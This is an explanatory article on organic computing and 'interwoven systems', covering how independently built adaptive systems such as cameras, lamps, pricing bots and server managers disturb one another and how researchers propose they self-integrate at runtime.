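# Interwoven systems and the self-integration of independently built adaptive systems

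## Adaptive systems and the organic computing approach

An adaptive system is a technical system that changes its own settings or behaviour while running to keep meeting its goals. Companies, cities and households run more and more of them, and systems from different makers often affect one another although nobody designed them to work together. Organic computing, a research programme that began in Germany in the early 2000s, deals with technical systems that adapt and organise themselves while remaining controllable. Since 2014, its researchers have used the term interwoven systems for systems that affect one another in this unplanned way. They study how these systems could detect such effects and arrange their own cooperation while running, which they call self-integration.

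As an example, suppose a railway company mounts a smart camera above a station concourse. Motors turn it left and right (pan) and up and down (tilt), the lens zooms in and out, and a small computer in the housing chooses all three values. Each combination of pan, tilt and zoom is a configuration, the general word for the settings a system can choose for itself. With 12 pan positions, 5 tilt positions and 4 zoom steps (all figures for this camera are invented), there are 12 × 5 × 4 = 240 configurations.

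The company also gives the camera the goal of recording as many passengers as possible at a resolution good enough to follow each of them across the concourse. To express this goal as a number that a computer can use, the engineers define a local reward, which here is the number of people the camera recorded at sufficient resolution during the last minute. The reward is local because the camera computes it from its own images and for its own goal, so it doesn't measure how well any other device is doing.

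The local reward is r = f(c, e), where c is the camera's configuration and e is everything else that affects the reward, such as the light, the crowd, or a pillar in the way. The camera controls only c. A configuration that yields a reward of 40 at eight, when commuters come through the west doors, may yield 3 at noon, when most people stand at the ticket machines. To adapt, the camera has to keep finding the best c as e changes.

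Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, define an organic system in much the same terms. It has sensors to perceive its environment and actuators (here the motors and the lens) to manipulate it. It adapts autonomously to current conditions and keeps improving its own utility, their word for how well it does its job. "Organic" refers to properties that resemble those of living things, such as resilience, and not to the use of living tissue.

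### Moving decisions into runtime

Design time is when engineers build and test a system, and runtime is when it operates. Traditional engineering makes nearly all decisions at design time. For the camera, the engineers would list the situations they expect, find the best configuration for each and store the results in a table. Ten crowd patterns under six kinds of light make 60 situations, and trying all 240 configurations in each for one minute takes 14,400 minutes, or ten days of continuous testing, which is tedious but possible. The table stops working a year later, when the company puts up a coffee kiosk in front of the west doors and none of the 60 situations describes the concourse any longer.

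Tomforde and colleagues argue that engineers who make static decisions at design time cannot anticipate operating conditions or foresee suitable reactions to them. Their motto is "Move design-time decisions into runtime!" *Self-improving System Integration*, a 2021 review by Bellman, Botev and colleagues, adds a reason for doing so that matters more when several systems are involved. Engineers define interfaces for systems to interact through, but systems also interact through the physical environment and through people, bypassing those interfaces. These interactions can surprise even careful designers who have tested extensively, and at runtime there may be no human expert able to step in.

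The purpose of the shift is robustness. Tomforde and colleagues claim in their 2017 paper that organic systems return faster to a corridor of acceptable performance after a disturbance. Contrary to a common misunderstanding, these systems do not generally perform better than conventional ones. On an ordinary day, a camera tuned by hand may well collect more reward than one that tunes itself. When the kiosk goes up, both lose reward, but only the self-tuning camera recovers without a technician. A fair test of an organic system therefore has to include disturbances and measure how far the reward falls and how long it takes to recover.

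The shift also has drawbacks. A camera that learns at runtime on a working concourse has to try configurations whose reward it cannot yet predict, and some of them will be bad. It also has to decide before the crowd has moved on. Tomforde and colleagues accept strict real-time and safety constraints on every change a system makes to itself, and conclude that engineers must rethink modelling, validation, verification and testing, all of which used to end before delivery. They also rule out elaborate pre-training, studies to find good parameters for the learning method, and continuous feedback from users, all of which make machine learning easier elsewhere. Given these limits, they prefer "self-improvement" to "self-optimisation", because a system that acts in real time on limited knowledge usually has to settle for a solution that is good enough.

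### The observer/controller loop

In organic computing, each system has two parts. The productive part does the technical job. In the camera, it consists of the motors, lens, image sensor and recording software. The other part, the observer/controller, monitors and adjusts the productive part in a loop. The observer gathers measurements and condenses them into a short description of the situation, such as a dense crowd at the west doors and low sun from the left. The controller uses this description and the user's goal to select a configuration, then applies it. The observer measures the local reward that follows, and the controller uses this reward to revise its estimate of how well that configuration works in that kind of situation. The user stays outside the loop but can change the goal or intervene.

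Feedback loops are much older than organic computing, and control theory has a mature mathematics for them. Tomforde, Hähner and colleagues pointed out in *Engineering and Mastering Interwoven Systems* (2014) that this mathematics mainly depends on complete and consistent models of the process under control. Nobody has such a model for a station crowd, for example, so organic systems typically rely on machine learning. Without a model, a system's main evidence about the effect of its own choices is its local reward, which is therefore central to what follows.

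Tomforde and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of degree, ranging from full external control to none, and they want systems to fall between these extremes. They ask that a system give reasons for its decisions on request, and that it turn to a human when its goals conflict and it cannot settle the trade-off alone.

### Self-organisation and emergence

So far the camera has changed only its own parameters, which the field calls self-configuration or self-adaptation. Self-organisation concerns a system's structure, meaning its components and the links among them. Suppose the railway company installs five cameras, and each hands over the tracking of a passenger to a neighbour when the passenger walks out of view. The cameras organise themselves if, without a control room directing them, they jointly determine which neighbours to hand over to and rearrange these links when one camera breaks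 down.

Emergence is behaviour of a whole system that no single part shows and that is not simply the sum of what the parts do. Tomforde and colleagues (2014) gave the example of a stable electricity grid, since no power plant can provide that stability alone. Emergent behaviour can also be harmful. If all five cameras ran the same software and maximised the same local reward, they would all turn to the west doors at eight in the morning, because that is where the people are. Each camera would receive a high reward while the rest of the concourse went unwatched. This blind spot would arise without any engineer programming it, and it could not be detected from any single camera's reward.

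For this reason, organic computing has aimed from the start at what it calls controlled self-organisation, a requirement that Tomforde and colleagues themselves describe as somewhat contradictory. In the example, one company owns all five cameras and has authority over every part of the system, so its engineers can easily fix the problem by rewriting the reward to count each passenger once across the whole group.

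### What the early projects took for granted

The name organic computing has two origins. The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg used it for a workshop he organised in 2001, with the aim of uniting neuroscience, molecular biology and software engineering. The engineering programme began with a workshop of the German computer science society in November 2002, where participants tried to predict the important technical developments of the next five to ten years. Twenty people from universities and industry wrote up the results as a position paper. At about the same time, IBM started a closely related programme, autonomic computing, which aimed at data centres that manage and repair themselves. From 2005 to 2011, the German Research Foundation funded a priority programme on organic computing in three two-year phases. According to Tomforde and colleagues, the plan was to understand self-organisation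 first, then build a toolbox of reusable methods, and finally apply the results, and the work continued beyond this plan.

In 2014 Tomforde and colleagues, who worked in the field themselves, identified a limitation of these projects when they wrote that organic computing research dealt with "mostly homogeneous and closed entities". The parts of a homogeneous system resemble one another, as five cameras with the same software do, and the designers of a closed system know which parts belong to it. Even where such a system organised itself, its engineers had designed it from one perspective on its purpose and had mostly left out the influence of other, independent systems.

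The passage comes from an article that calls for a new research agenda, and researchers who make such calls have a motive to make the gap look wide. The article itself cites research that had already dealt with many interacting parts, in traffic lights whose intersection controllers coordinate with one another. But traffic lights in one network share a purpose, and their designers can plan how they should coordinate. Seven years later, Bellman and colleagues made the same assessment, that there had been considerable success with stand-alone adaptive systems but that integrating several different ones posed substantial challenges.

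The assumption hid a problem that appears when a shop in the concourse installs another maker's adaptive camera, with lamps that brighten whenever its picture is too dark. The lamps dazzle the railway's camera at certain angles. The railway camera's reward is now r = f(c, d, e), where d is the configuration of the shop's camera. The railway's engineers have no access to d, and their camera handles it as part of the environment, like the weather. The two cameras have 240 × 240 = 57,600 joint configurations, which neither company can test because neither controls both cameras. Tomforde and colleagues made the general point that research projects had learned to make systems adapt to a changing environment, but that in most real settings other adaptive systems make up that environment and change in response.

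### The research since 2014

The 2014 article named the problem. The first workshop on self-improving system integration (SISSY) was held in London on 8 September of the same year. *Self-Improving System Integration* (Bellman, Tomforde and Würtz, 2014) introduced the workshop's nine papers, which raised most of the themes that later work took up. The first paper, by Kirstie Bellman and others, described interwoven systems as the basic problem. Another proposed systems that reason about their own goals as well as their settings, and two dealt with trust and attack in open systems, where some participants may be unreliable or hostile.

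The workshop then met every year, in Grenoble in 2015 and in Würzburg in 2016. The connection to organic computing became explicit at the third meeting. According to the preface by Bellman, Tomforde and Würtz (2016) in *Self-Improving System Integration*, the meeting's opening paper set out an organic computing architecture for interwoven systems. Between 2015 and 2019, a separate line of narrower, more technical papers studied how a system can tell from its own measurements that another system's configuration affects its reward, which is the railway camera's problem with d. The field came closest to working algorithms in these papers.

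In *Self-Improving System Integration*, Bellman, Botev and colleagues (2018) reported on the field's status and challenges after five years of the workshop. A longer review in 2021 offered definitions, a taxonomy and a list of open problems. Nine of the ten people who wrote the first review also wrote the second. The community is small and has mostly assessed its own work, so its admissions of shortcomings are stronger evidence than its praise. In 2021 Bellman and colleagues conceded that the initiative had not yet fully achieved its goal.

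The twelfth workshop took place in Tokyo on 29 September 2025. According to the published programme (SISSY, 2025), six of its twelve papers were vision papers, five presented research and one reported experience. Their subjects included a fleet of autonomous water taxis, the monitoring of storage rooms, and explanations for groups of software agents. The call for papers still included the statement from the 2014 preface that "standard system integration and testing is not feasible any more".

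A thirteenth workshop probably met in 2026, but this is not certain. Since 2020 the series has been part of ACSOS, a yearly conference on autonomic computing and self-organising systems. In a call of 10 April, ACSOS (2026) listed the workshop among four that it would host in Cesena, Italy, between 7 and 11 September. Emilia Romagna News 24's *UNIBO* (2026) reported that the conference opened on 7 September and that its themes included the use of large language models in self-adaptive systems, but did not mention the workshop. An advance notice in this series has been wrong before. In January 2017 Tomforde and colleagues expected the fourth workshop to meet in Columbus, Ohio, but SISSY's list of past meetings places it in Tucson.

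## What makes a set of systems interwoven

The shop's lamps and the camera's own motors both change what the railway's camera can see. A definition of interwoven systems has to separate these two cases, because the railway's engineers can't solve the problem of the lamps on their own. In 2014, Tomforde and colleagues based their definition on two older terms from military systems engineering, "system of systems" and "federation of systems".

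### Systems of systems

Engineers usually call something a system if its parts together do what none of them could do alone. By that standard, a personal computer is already a system of systems, because its disk drive and monitor are systems too. Maier (1998) concluded in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* that the term, taken formally, distinguishes nothing, and proposed two criteria to make it useful. Operational independence means that the component systems can still do useful work when separated. Managerial independence means that they actually run separately, at least partly for their own purposes, while belonging to the whole. A missile lacks operational independence because its motor, body and sensor are no use apart. An air-defence network meets both criteria if each of its radars and missile batteries can still operate alone and no single authority buys and commands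 them all.

Maier rejected two features that other writers had treated as typical, the complexity of the components and their geographic distribution. He argued that a classification is useful to engineers only if systems in different classes have to be engineered differently. An air-defence network under one strong authority poses much the same design problem on a single ship as it does across hundreds of square miles. Splitting the authority changes the problem at either size, because the engineers then control little beyond the interfaces and have to give every participant a reason to cooperate.

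The 2014 article nevertheless lists five characteristics, which reached it through Sage and Cuppan's *On the Systems Engineering and Management of Systems of Systems* (2001). Sage and Cuppan added geographic distribution, emergent behaviour and evolutionary development to the two kinds of independence, and credited all five to Maier. They also counted something as a system of systems when "all or a majority" of the five are present. This is much looser than Maier's rule, because a large distributed system that one owner fully controls could qualify without either kind of independence.

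### Federations without a central authority

Annette Krygiel, a former programme manager at the US Defense Mapping Agency, defined a federation of systems in *Behind the Wizard's Curtain* (1999), a book from the Pentagon's research programme on command and control. It is a system of systems "managed without central authority and direction", whose members take part by agreement, as national forces did in the Bosnian peacekeeping operation. A federation generally has more autonomy, heterogeneity and dispersion than other systems of systems. Krygiel set no exact boundary on these three scales, and a system can move along them. The Internet, for example, began under the direction of the US Department of Defense and became a federation as that direction faded.

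Maier had already sorted systems of systems into three types. A directed system has a central management that runs it for specific purposes. In a collaborative system, a central body can set standards but not enforce them. A virtual system has neither a central management nor an agreed purpose, and it may be accidental; his examples are the World Wide Web and national economies. IEEE's *Systems Of Systems* lists a fourth type, acknowledged, with recognised objectives and limited authority. The theory therefore included accidental coupling sixteen years before anyone spoke of interwoven systems, so any novelty in the 2014 definition must come from something else.

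### The eight characteristics

Tomforde and colleagues reworded the five characteristics and added mutual influences, heterogeneity and uncertainty. Heterogeneity was already one of Krygiel's scales, so the main additions are mutual influences and uncertainty. The article does not state the exclusions in the table explicitly, but they follow from its wording.

| Characteristic | Meaning in the 2014 article | Example of what it excludes |
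|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | The component systems organise themselves, and no central control is possible | A missile and its parts |
| Managerial independence | People maintain each system separately, usually in different administrative domains | Machines that one team updates and switches off as a unit |
| Geographic distribution | The systems are separate and linked, though one building is enough | A single device |
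| Emergent behaviour | Coupling produces good or bad effects that no component shows alone | Parking meters that each merely count their own coins |
| Evolutionary development | The composition changes over time and during operation | An installation that one supplier delivers complete and nobody alters |
| Mutual influences | When one system adapts, others may have to adapt in response | Systems that share a building without affecting one another's results |
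| Heterogeneity | The set is open, nobody controls membership, and partners may be unpredictable or malicious | Five cameras of one make under one owner |
| Uncertainty | Nobody can fully predict how the systems will behave | A coupled set for which engineers have a complete model |

Some of these characteristics exclude far more systems than others. Geographic distribution excludes hardly any once a single building counts, and almost any technical system with users has limited predictability. The definition therefore depends mainly on heterogeneity, mutual influences and the two kinds of independence.

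A set of systems has to meet all eight and two further conditions. It must face changes at runtime that nobody anticipated at design time, such as new members, links or goals. It must also be an ultra-large-scale system, a term from a 2006 study at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute for systems with a very great number of elements over a very wide area. Engineers of ultra-large-scale systems planned to adapt them through models that include the interactions across the whole network. In their 2014 article, Tomforde and colleagues adopted the scale but rejected this method, and they did not assume that such models exist.

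### The article's own four cases

Power supply is the only case that Tomforde and colleagues checked against every characteristic. Power plants can run independently of one another and are to some extent separate businesses. They stand far apart, keep the grid stable only in combination, and are added and removed over the years. The article describes these characteristics as already present, but claims that mutual influences, heterogeneity and uncertainty become necessary for mastering future grids. "Necessary" is an odd word here, because engineers have to master influences such as the surplus electricity from a plant that raises its output to supply heat. By this account, the grid of 2014 was only on its way to being interwoven, because all eight characteristics must hold.

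High-performance computing fits less well. A high-performance computing landscape consists of several clusters, often at several sites, with processors, memory and networks from different vendors. Operators extend it bit by bit, so several generations of hardware and software run together in untested combinations. The article describes both kinds of independence and geographic distribution as "clearly" present and cites a brief Google outage in August 2013 as harmful emergence. It does not assess the three added characteristics individually, and its claim of managerial independence is open to doubt wherever one company runs all the clusters.

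Road traffic is the strongest of the four examples. Controllers at intersections react to the vehicles they detect, route guidance changes where those vehicles go, and drivers still decide for themselves. Different authorities run the intersections and the other carriers, such as railways and airlines. A district cannot measure its own success in isolation, because its pollution and stops per traveller depend partly on neighbouring roads. All eight characteristics fit well if the traffic lights and the route guidance belong to different organisations.

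The component systems of a social platform are hard to identify. The article treats a wiki or a social network as two layers, the software and the people who use it. But a wiki does no useful work without contributors, so the two layers are not operationally independent. Search engines are a good example of influence in both directions, because the ranking of pages affects which links people create, and the links affect the ranking. A search engine and the publishing software of separate companies that adjust their pages to its ranking would meet the definition better than a platform and its users.

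*An Organic Computing Perspective on Self-Improving System Interweaving at Runtime* (Tomforde, Rudolph and colleagues, 2016) describes a fifth case, the German railways. One public institution used to operate both the trains and the rail network. After European deregulation, an infrastructure manager kept the network and rented slots on it to train operators. The winner of a regional tender usually founds a new subsidiary, which stays for ten to fifteen years and has its own operations department that must coordinate with the others. A single system became several because of a change in who controlled the trains rather than in how they ran. This supports Maier's view that authority matters more than size or distance.

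### Two cameras and a cluster of services

The two cameras in the station concourse meet all eight characteristics. Each works without the other, each has its own owner and maker, and the shop added its camera later. The dazzling is an effect neither camera produces alone, the railway's camera has to adapt when the lamps change, and neither company can predict the outcome. But the definition requires an ultra-large-scale system, so it excludes these two cameras and the later camera experiments, which have two to six devices.

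Suppose an online retailer runs several hundred adaptive services in one large data centre. One service adds servers when demand rises, another moves data closer to the programs that use it, and separate teams maintain them. Tomforde and colleagues would count this as an interwoven system, because they include large data centres in the category. They consider systems managerially independent even when they "belong to the same authority", as long as people handle them separately to keep maintenance manageable.

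Sommerville's *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems* interprets managerial independence more strictly, as management by separate organisations with their own policies and rules, which would exclude the retailer. Maier's examples are a little looser, since some of his air-defence components belong to different programme offices within one military. He is concerned with who can direct the whole in practice, and formal authority is a poor guide to that. In his example of the International Space Station, NASA had considerable authority over the purposes and specifications of the components, but the station could not stay in orbit without one Russian component, and the integrating organisation had little power to ensure it arrived on time.

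If two of the retailer's services disturb each other, its technical director can order both teams to share their settings or to merge the services. The railway and the shop can't give each other orders. The 2014 definition therefore includes the retailer's case, which an owner can settle by instruction, and excludes the case of the railway and the shop, which nobody can. That is the wrong way round for a field meant to help where knowledge and authority are missing.

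### The remedy inside the definition

Several of the eight characteristics describe what such a set of systems should be able to do rather than what it is. Under emergent behaviour, Tomforde and colleagues wrote that interwoven systems can recognise emergence and act accordingly. Under heterogeneity they listed mechanisms for security and trust, and under mutual influences they called for "a kind of smartness" in cooperation. Taken literally, these requirements exclude systems that harm one another without detecting it, although those systems need help the most. Eckl (2018), in *Organic Computing as Chance for Interwoven Systems*, restated the list in stricter terms, writing that an interwoven system "must prevent all kinds of uncontrollable behavior by itself". Under that requirement, two systems that drive each other into oscillation would not count as interwoven.

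The 2016 paper fixed the problem of size. Its definition lists only four properties: mutual influences that nobody defined at design time, heterogeneity, uncertainty, and deadlines that the systems have to meet. Tomforde and colleagues now allowed for simple instances that engineers can handle with existing methods. Mumbuveetil Sasankan (2018), in *Mutual Influences in Interwoven Systems and their detection*, likewise wrote of anything from several subsystems to a huge number. Under the 2016 definition, the two cameras are no longer too few to qualify.

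The revision is worse in another respect. It defines interwoven systems as systems in which as many elements as possible have "interweaving capabilities", which are detecting and modelling dependencies, adapting goals, continuous redesign and long-term self-improvement. The paper's own motivating examples do not fit this definition. In 2007, a Windows update caused computers around the world to restart at about the same time, and the flood of logins that followed put Skype out of service for two days. Nothing in the paper's account suggests that either system could model its dependence on the other. The paper presents interweaving as something that already happens, but hardly any interwoven systems existed under its definition.

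By 2021 self-integration, the proposed remedy, had become the core of the definition. Bellman and colleagues described interwoven systems as "systems that integrate themselves and adapt as necessary", in response to their own behaviour and to one another, in open and unpredictable environments. Shortly afterwards they called self-improving integration the solution to the interwoven systems problem. These statements contradict each other if they use "integration" in the same sense, because every interwoven system would already have the solution, and a system without it would not be interwoven and so could not have the problem.

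The description would not be circular if "integrate themselves" covered the implicit kind of self-integration that the same review describes, in which systems affect one another through a shared environment without any common purpose. It would then mean only that the systems become coupled without anyone planning it. But this reading conflicts with the review's general definition of self-integration as a process of linking systems "so as to accomplish system goals". The shop's lamps dazzle the railway's camera without serving anyone's goal, so the defence works only if that definition is set aside.

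*Interwoven Systems*, by Bellman, Tomforde and Würtz, avoids a circular definition by describing the problem without assuming that self-integration is the answer. It describes a collection of entities that do not belong to one authority and are together "less like a body and more like a community". It then argues that the participants have to organise themselves, because no outside controller could keep up with every participant's changing goals, resources and circumstances. A reader can accept the description and still dispute the argument, for instance because it counts against an outside controller but not against a fixed rule that limits how bright a lamp may be.

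### A definition that leaves the remedy open

The concept is most useful as the name of a situation, so that an interwoven system is a set of coupled adaptive systems under different authorities whose interactions nobody fully planned at design time. Neither the number of systems nor their ability to cope matters. The two cameras qualify, but the railway company's own five cameras do not. The retailer's services qualify only to the extent that no one in the company can direct them all in practice, which makes authority a matter of degree, as it was for Krygiel. The 2016 paper gives some support to this modest reading, because it uses the term to direct research towards a growing number of existing systems rather than to define a novel class.

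Under Maier's test for a classification, engineers need the extra term only if it marks out a distinct task. The members of a federation know one another and have decided to cooperate, so they can agree on an interface standard, as the developers of the Internet did. The railway and the shop have no such agreement, and their cameras affect each other through light in the concourse, where there is no interface to standardise. Before such systems can cooperate, each has to detect that its reward depends on a device its designers did not know about. Because that device also adapts, the finding may soon be out of date. Maier's virtual systems of systems can also arise by accident, but his account gives no method for detecting these dependencies and does not require the parts to be adaptive.

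Under this definition, self-integration is one of several competing proposals. The shopkeeper could fit shades to the lamps after a phone call, or the station owner could ban bright lamps from the concourse. Both remedies are cheap, but they require someone to notice the dazzle and trace it to the shop.

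## How separately sound systems disturb one another

The shop's lamps and the railway's camera both work as their makers intended, and a technician who tested either alone would find no fault. The problem comes from coupling, which is any way that one system's behaviour changes what another measures or achieves. Independently built systems affect one another through messages, shared resources, the physical environment and people.

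### Routes of coupling

Messages can cause trouble even when they arrive intact. *Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing* (Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer, 2015) describes a household music system that uses movement sensors to locate the listener and adjusts its loudspeakers to that location. If the owner adds infrared sensors, the music system may misinterpret their readings and play music to a pet.

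Systems that share a resource affect one another even if they exchange no messages. *No “Power” Struggles* (Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2008) gives an example from data centres. One commercially available controller sets the speed of a server's processor to match demand, and another lowers the same speed when the server exceeds its power limit. Without coordination, the first can overwrite the second's setting, and the server eventually overheats.

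Even simple devices affect one another through the physical environment. Automatic shutters that close against the afternoon sun darken a room, and the lighting system turns up its lamps. The surplus electricity in the 2014 article by Tomforde and colleagues arises in a similar way, when a combined heat and power plant raises its output because a district heating network needs more heat than expected. The mechanism is plausible, but the case is hypothetical, since they wrote only that this "might" happen and named no plant or date.

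The fourth route is through people. Suppose an electricity supplier lowers its price at ten in the evening, and thousands of drivers set their cars to start charging then. The chargers never communicate, but together they create a new peak in demand, and the supplier may respond by changing the price again. Mumbuveetil Sasankan listed both simultaneous charging and price incentives among the challenges of future grids. Tomforde and colleagues argued that designers of such incentives need a model of how consumers will respond collectively, because consumers adapt too.

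Engineers' options for handling a coupling depend less on its route than on whether they know about it. Kantert and colleagues called an influence direct if the systems are aware of each other, in which case engineers can include it in a system's control rule. They called it indirect if a system is unaware of the other or can't observe its actions. The shop's lamps influence the railway's camera indirectly, but the influence would become direct if the shop sent the railway a live record of their brightness, even though the light would be the same.

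### Several controllers, one error

The simplest harmful coupling requires only that several devices act to correct the same error. Suppose tenants in the concourse install lamps of different makes, each with a light sensor and a target of 300 lux (the unit of illumination). Once a second, every lamp measures the error e, which is the target minus the measured level in lux, and adds k × e to its light. If the concourse is too bright, e is negative and the lamp dims. The gain k expresses how strongly a controller reacts to an error of a given size.

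A single lamp with k = 0.8 that measures an error of 10 lux adds 8, which leaves an error of 2. In the next second it adds 1.6, which leaves 0.4. If n such lamps measure an error e at the same moment, they add nke between them, which leaves an error of e − nke = (1 − nk)e. The error therefore changes by a factor of 1 − nk each second.

| Lamps with k = 0.8 | Factor | Error in successive seconds (lux) | Result |
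|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 10, 2, 0.4, 0.08 | Settles smoothly |
| 2 | −0.6 | 10, −6, 3.6, −2.16 | Overshoots every time but settles |
| 3 | −1.4 | 10, −14, 19.6, −27.44 | Swings grow |

The third lamp is identical to the first two and passed the same factory tests. When the concourse is 10 lux too dark, each lamp adds 8 lux, and the total of 24 makes it 14 lux too bright. The lamps then remove 33.6 lux and overshoot in the other direction. The error dies out only if the factor is between −1 and 1, so nk must be between 0 and 2. Real lamps can't go above full power or below zero, so the swings would eventually stop growing and the concourse would flicker between bright and dark.

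Timing matters as much as gain. If the three lamps took turns, each measuring again after the previous one had acted, a full round would multiply the error by 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, and the light would be right almost immediately. The light oscillates because all three lamps respond to the same measurement without allowing for the others' responses.

Runaway feedback is a different fault, in which a quantity keeps growing in one direction. It occurs when two systems each respond to a rise in the other's output by raising their own. It requires a factor above 1, which these lamps can't produce because each of them acts to reduce the error.

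### A best setting that moves

A lamp has one number to adjust and a clear direction in which to adjust it. The railway's camera has to choose among 240 configurations. Engineers often picture such a choice as a fitness landscape, in which each point is a configuration and its height is the reward. The system searches for the highest peak. Engineers can cope with a landscape that changes slowly. For example, Kantert and colleagues noted that an aircraft's controller can adapt its rule as the aircraft burns fuel.

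They called a landscape self-referential if a system changes the landscape's shape by moving towards the current peak. Suppose the railway's camera has a small light of its own and watches either the west doors or the ticket machines. The shop's camera gets its best pictures where the concourse is bright, so it turns towards the spot lit by the railway's camera, and its dazzling lamps turn with it. The railway camera's rewards (again invented) are as follows:

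| Railway's camera watches | Reward if the shop's lamps face the doors | Reward if the shop's lamps face the machines |
|---|---|---|
| West doors | 10 | 40 |
| Ticket machines | 30 | 5 |

While the shop's lamps face the machines, the railway's camera gets its highest reward, 40, at the doors. The shop's camera then follows the light to the doors, and the reward there falls to 10. The highest reward is now 30, at the machines, but soon after the railway's camera turns there, the lamps follow again and its reward falls to 5. Each move is correct for the latest reward landscape, but the railway's camera never reaches a setting that stays best.

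How much this chase lowers the railway camera's average reward depends on how fast each side reacts. If every reward in the cycle lasts one minute, the railway's camera averages (40 + 10 + 30 + 5) ÷ 4 = 21.25. If the shop's camera follows within a second, the average drops to about 7.5, and the railway's camera would do better to stay at the doors for a reward of 10. The landscape doesn't show either average because it gives the reward for each configuration only while the shop's camera stays still.

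Kantert and colleagues likewise wrote that coupled systems can become unstable depending on how quickly their processes respond. They named automated stock trading as an example but described no particular incident. Changing goals can also reshape a landscape. Bellman and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a traffic controller normally minimises average waiting time but may switch to clearing as many vehicles as possible when the roads are full. A neighbouring junction would then receive a different flow of cars, so its best timing would change even though the junction itself had not.

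### Documented cases

The best-documented case involving systems with separate owners is a runaway book price. In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Amazon listed two new copies, each for more than a million dollars, from the sellers profnath and bordeebook. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* recounts how Eisen worked out the pattern by checking the page repeatedly. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

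A full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they doubled roughly every three days. Either rule is harmless against a competitor with a fixed price, because it sets its own price once and then keeps it there. Together, the two rules raised bordeebook's price to $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's. From there, bordeebook's price would take 51 rounds to return to its peak.

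Eisen inferred how the two programs worked from the prices, without seeing either program. His two multipliers matched the prices exactly for a week, which makes any other explanation unlikely. The sellers' motives are less certain. He thought that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition, and that bordeebook did not own a copy and charged enough to buy one if an order came in. He also noted that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the spiral, even if the programs did not cooperate and neither seller knew about the other's rule.

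The strongest evidence for oscillation comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Coordinating multiple autonomic managers to achieve specified power-performance tradeoffs*, Kephart, Chan and colleagues (2007) ran two existing IBM management products on one real server. The performance manager limited how many requests the server handled at a time. The power manager slowed the processor when necessary to keep the server's power draw within a set limit, which was 100 watts in this test. The researchers kept the number of clients constant, so they expected the performance manager to find a steady setting easily. Instead, processor speed, utilisation and several other quantities oscillated widely throughout the experiment.

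The cause was a wrong processor speed in the performance manager's calculation of how many cycles a request needs. It used the default speed of 3000 MHz, although the power manager usually kept the speed lower. For example, with invented figures, a processor that is fully busy at 2000 MHz and completes 40 requests a second uses 50 million cycles per request, but the calculation with 3000 MHz gives 75 million. Because the performance manager overestimated the cycles each request needed, it admitted fewer requests at a time. Utilisation and power consumption fell, the power manager raised the speed, and the estimated cycles per request fell. The performance manager then admitted more requests, and the cycle started again. The two managers also worked on very different timescales, since the power manager adjusted the speed every 64 milliseconds while the performance manager based its estimates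 on the last five minutes.

Kephart and colleagues then passed the true processor speed to the performance manager, and the oscillations stopped. Their study is better evidence about causes than any account of an outage, because they tested the suspected cause by removing it. It is weaker evidence about interwoven systems, because both products came from one company and the fix depended on researchers who had access to both and time for what they called careful study.

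Raghavendra and colleagues identified a possible runaway in the same kind of installation. A consolidation program moves work onto fewer servers so it can switch off the rest. If a power limiter slows those servers, the consolidation program may count their reduced activity as spare capacity and move still more work onto them. They presented this as a danger of running existing products together and did not report an actual failure.

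The Google outage that Tomforde and colleagues cited in 2014 as harmful emergence doesn't belong on this list. Their source, *Google's Four Minute Blackout Examined* (Schwartz, 2013), reported that on 16 August 2013 between 50 and 70 per cent of requests to Google failed for about a minute, and that full service returned after four minutes. It also stated that Google had not explained the outage. One analyst quoted in the article guessed that somebody had probably "unplugged something", which would be an ordinary fault. A network expert who spoke to International Business Times suspected an internet provider at one or more of the data centres, and Google declined to comment there too. Neither report shows that several sound systems disturbed one another.

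Google published a cause for an outage in August 2016. According to Fortune (2016), the company was routinely moving customers' applications from one data centre to another while updating the software on its traffic routers. Both procedures usually work, but here they interfered with each other. Because a single company ran both and could have scheduled them for different days, the case is weak evidence about systems under separate authorities.

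The record therefore contains only one spiral between independent sellers, one oscillation that researchers reproduced and explained, and several plausible mechanisms with no recorded incident. These cases show that separately sound systems can fail together, but not how often they do. A count of published cases would not establish the frequency either, because Kephart's team found the oscillation by accident and needed access to both products to explain it.

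### The argument for runtime handling

Researchers in organic computing conclude that systems have to deal with such couplings while running. Two of their premises are that a system's environment contains other systems and that these systems adapt too, as in the example of the railway's camera. The second premise matters in the bookselling example because each seller's price would have been easy to predict if the other had not reacted to it.

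According to the third premise, nobody knows at design time which systems will meet. The plainest reason, given by Kantert and colleagues, is that engineers can't test a device together with one that nobody has invented yet. Engineers may not have access to existing products either. Kansal, Liu and colleagues (2009) observed in *Semantic-less Coordination of Power Management and Application Performance* that engineers often can't design power controls jointly because they can't see all the modules involved, as with commodity software that runs on many platforms.

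Bellman and colleagues added that the membership and goals of an interwoven system keep changing, so engineers cannot "freeze" its configuration and certify it once. Together, the premises support the conclusion that testing every combination before delivery can't work in an open environment. It doesn't follow that the systems must manage their couplings at runtime, because control theory offers another way to obtain assurance in advance.

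### The control-theory objection

In the lamp example, the lamps settle whenever nk is less than 2. If a product standard limits every lamp to k = 0.5, three lamps at that limit have a factor of −0.5, and the error shrinks from 10 to −5 to 2.5. Their makers don't have to know one another, share data or test their products together. The standard covers future lamps as well as existing ones, provided they comply. It also doesn't require a detailed model of the concourse, so the complaint by Tomforde and colleagues that control theory mainly depends on complete models applies only in part.

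Control theorists have general results of this kind, such as the small-gain theorem, which guarantees that two stable systems in a feedback loop remain stable together if the product of their gains is below one. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it amplifies its input. The theorem applies regardless of who built the systems. The booksellers' multipliers had a product above one, and a rule against that could have prevented the spiral.

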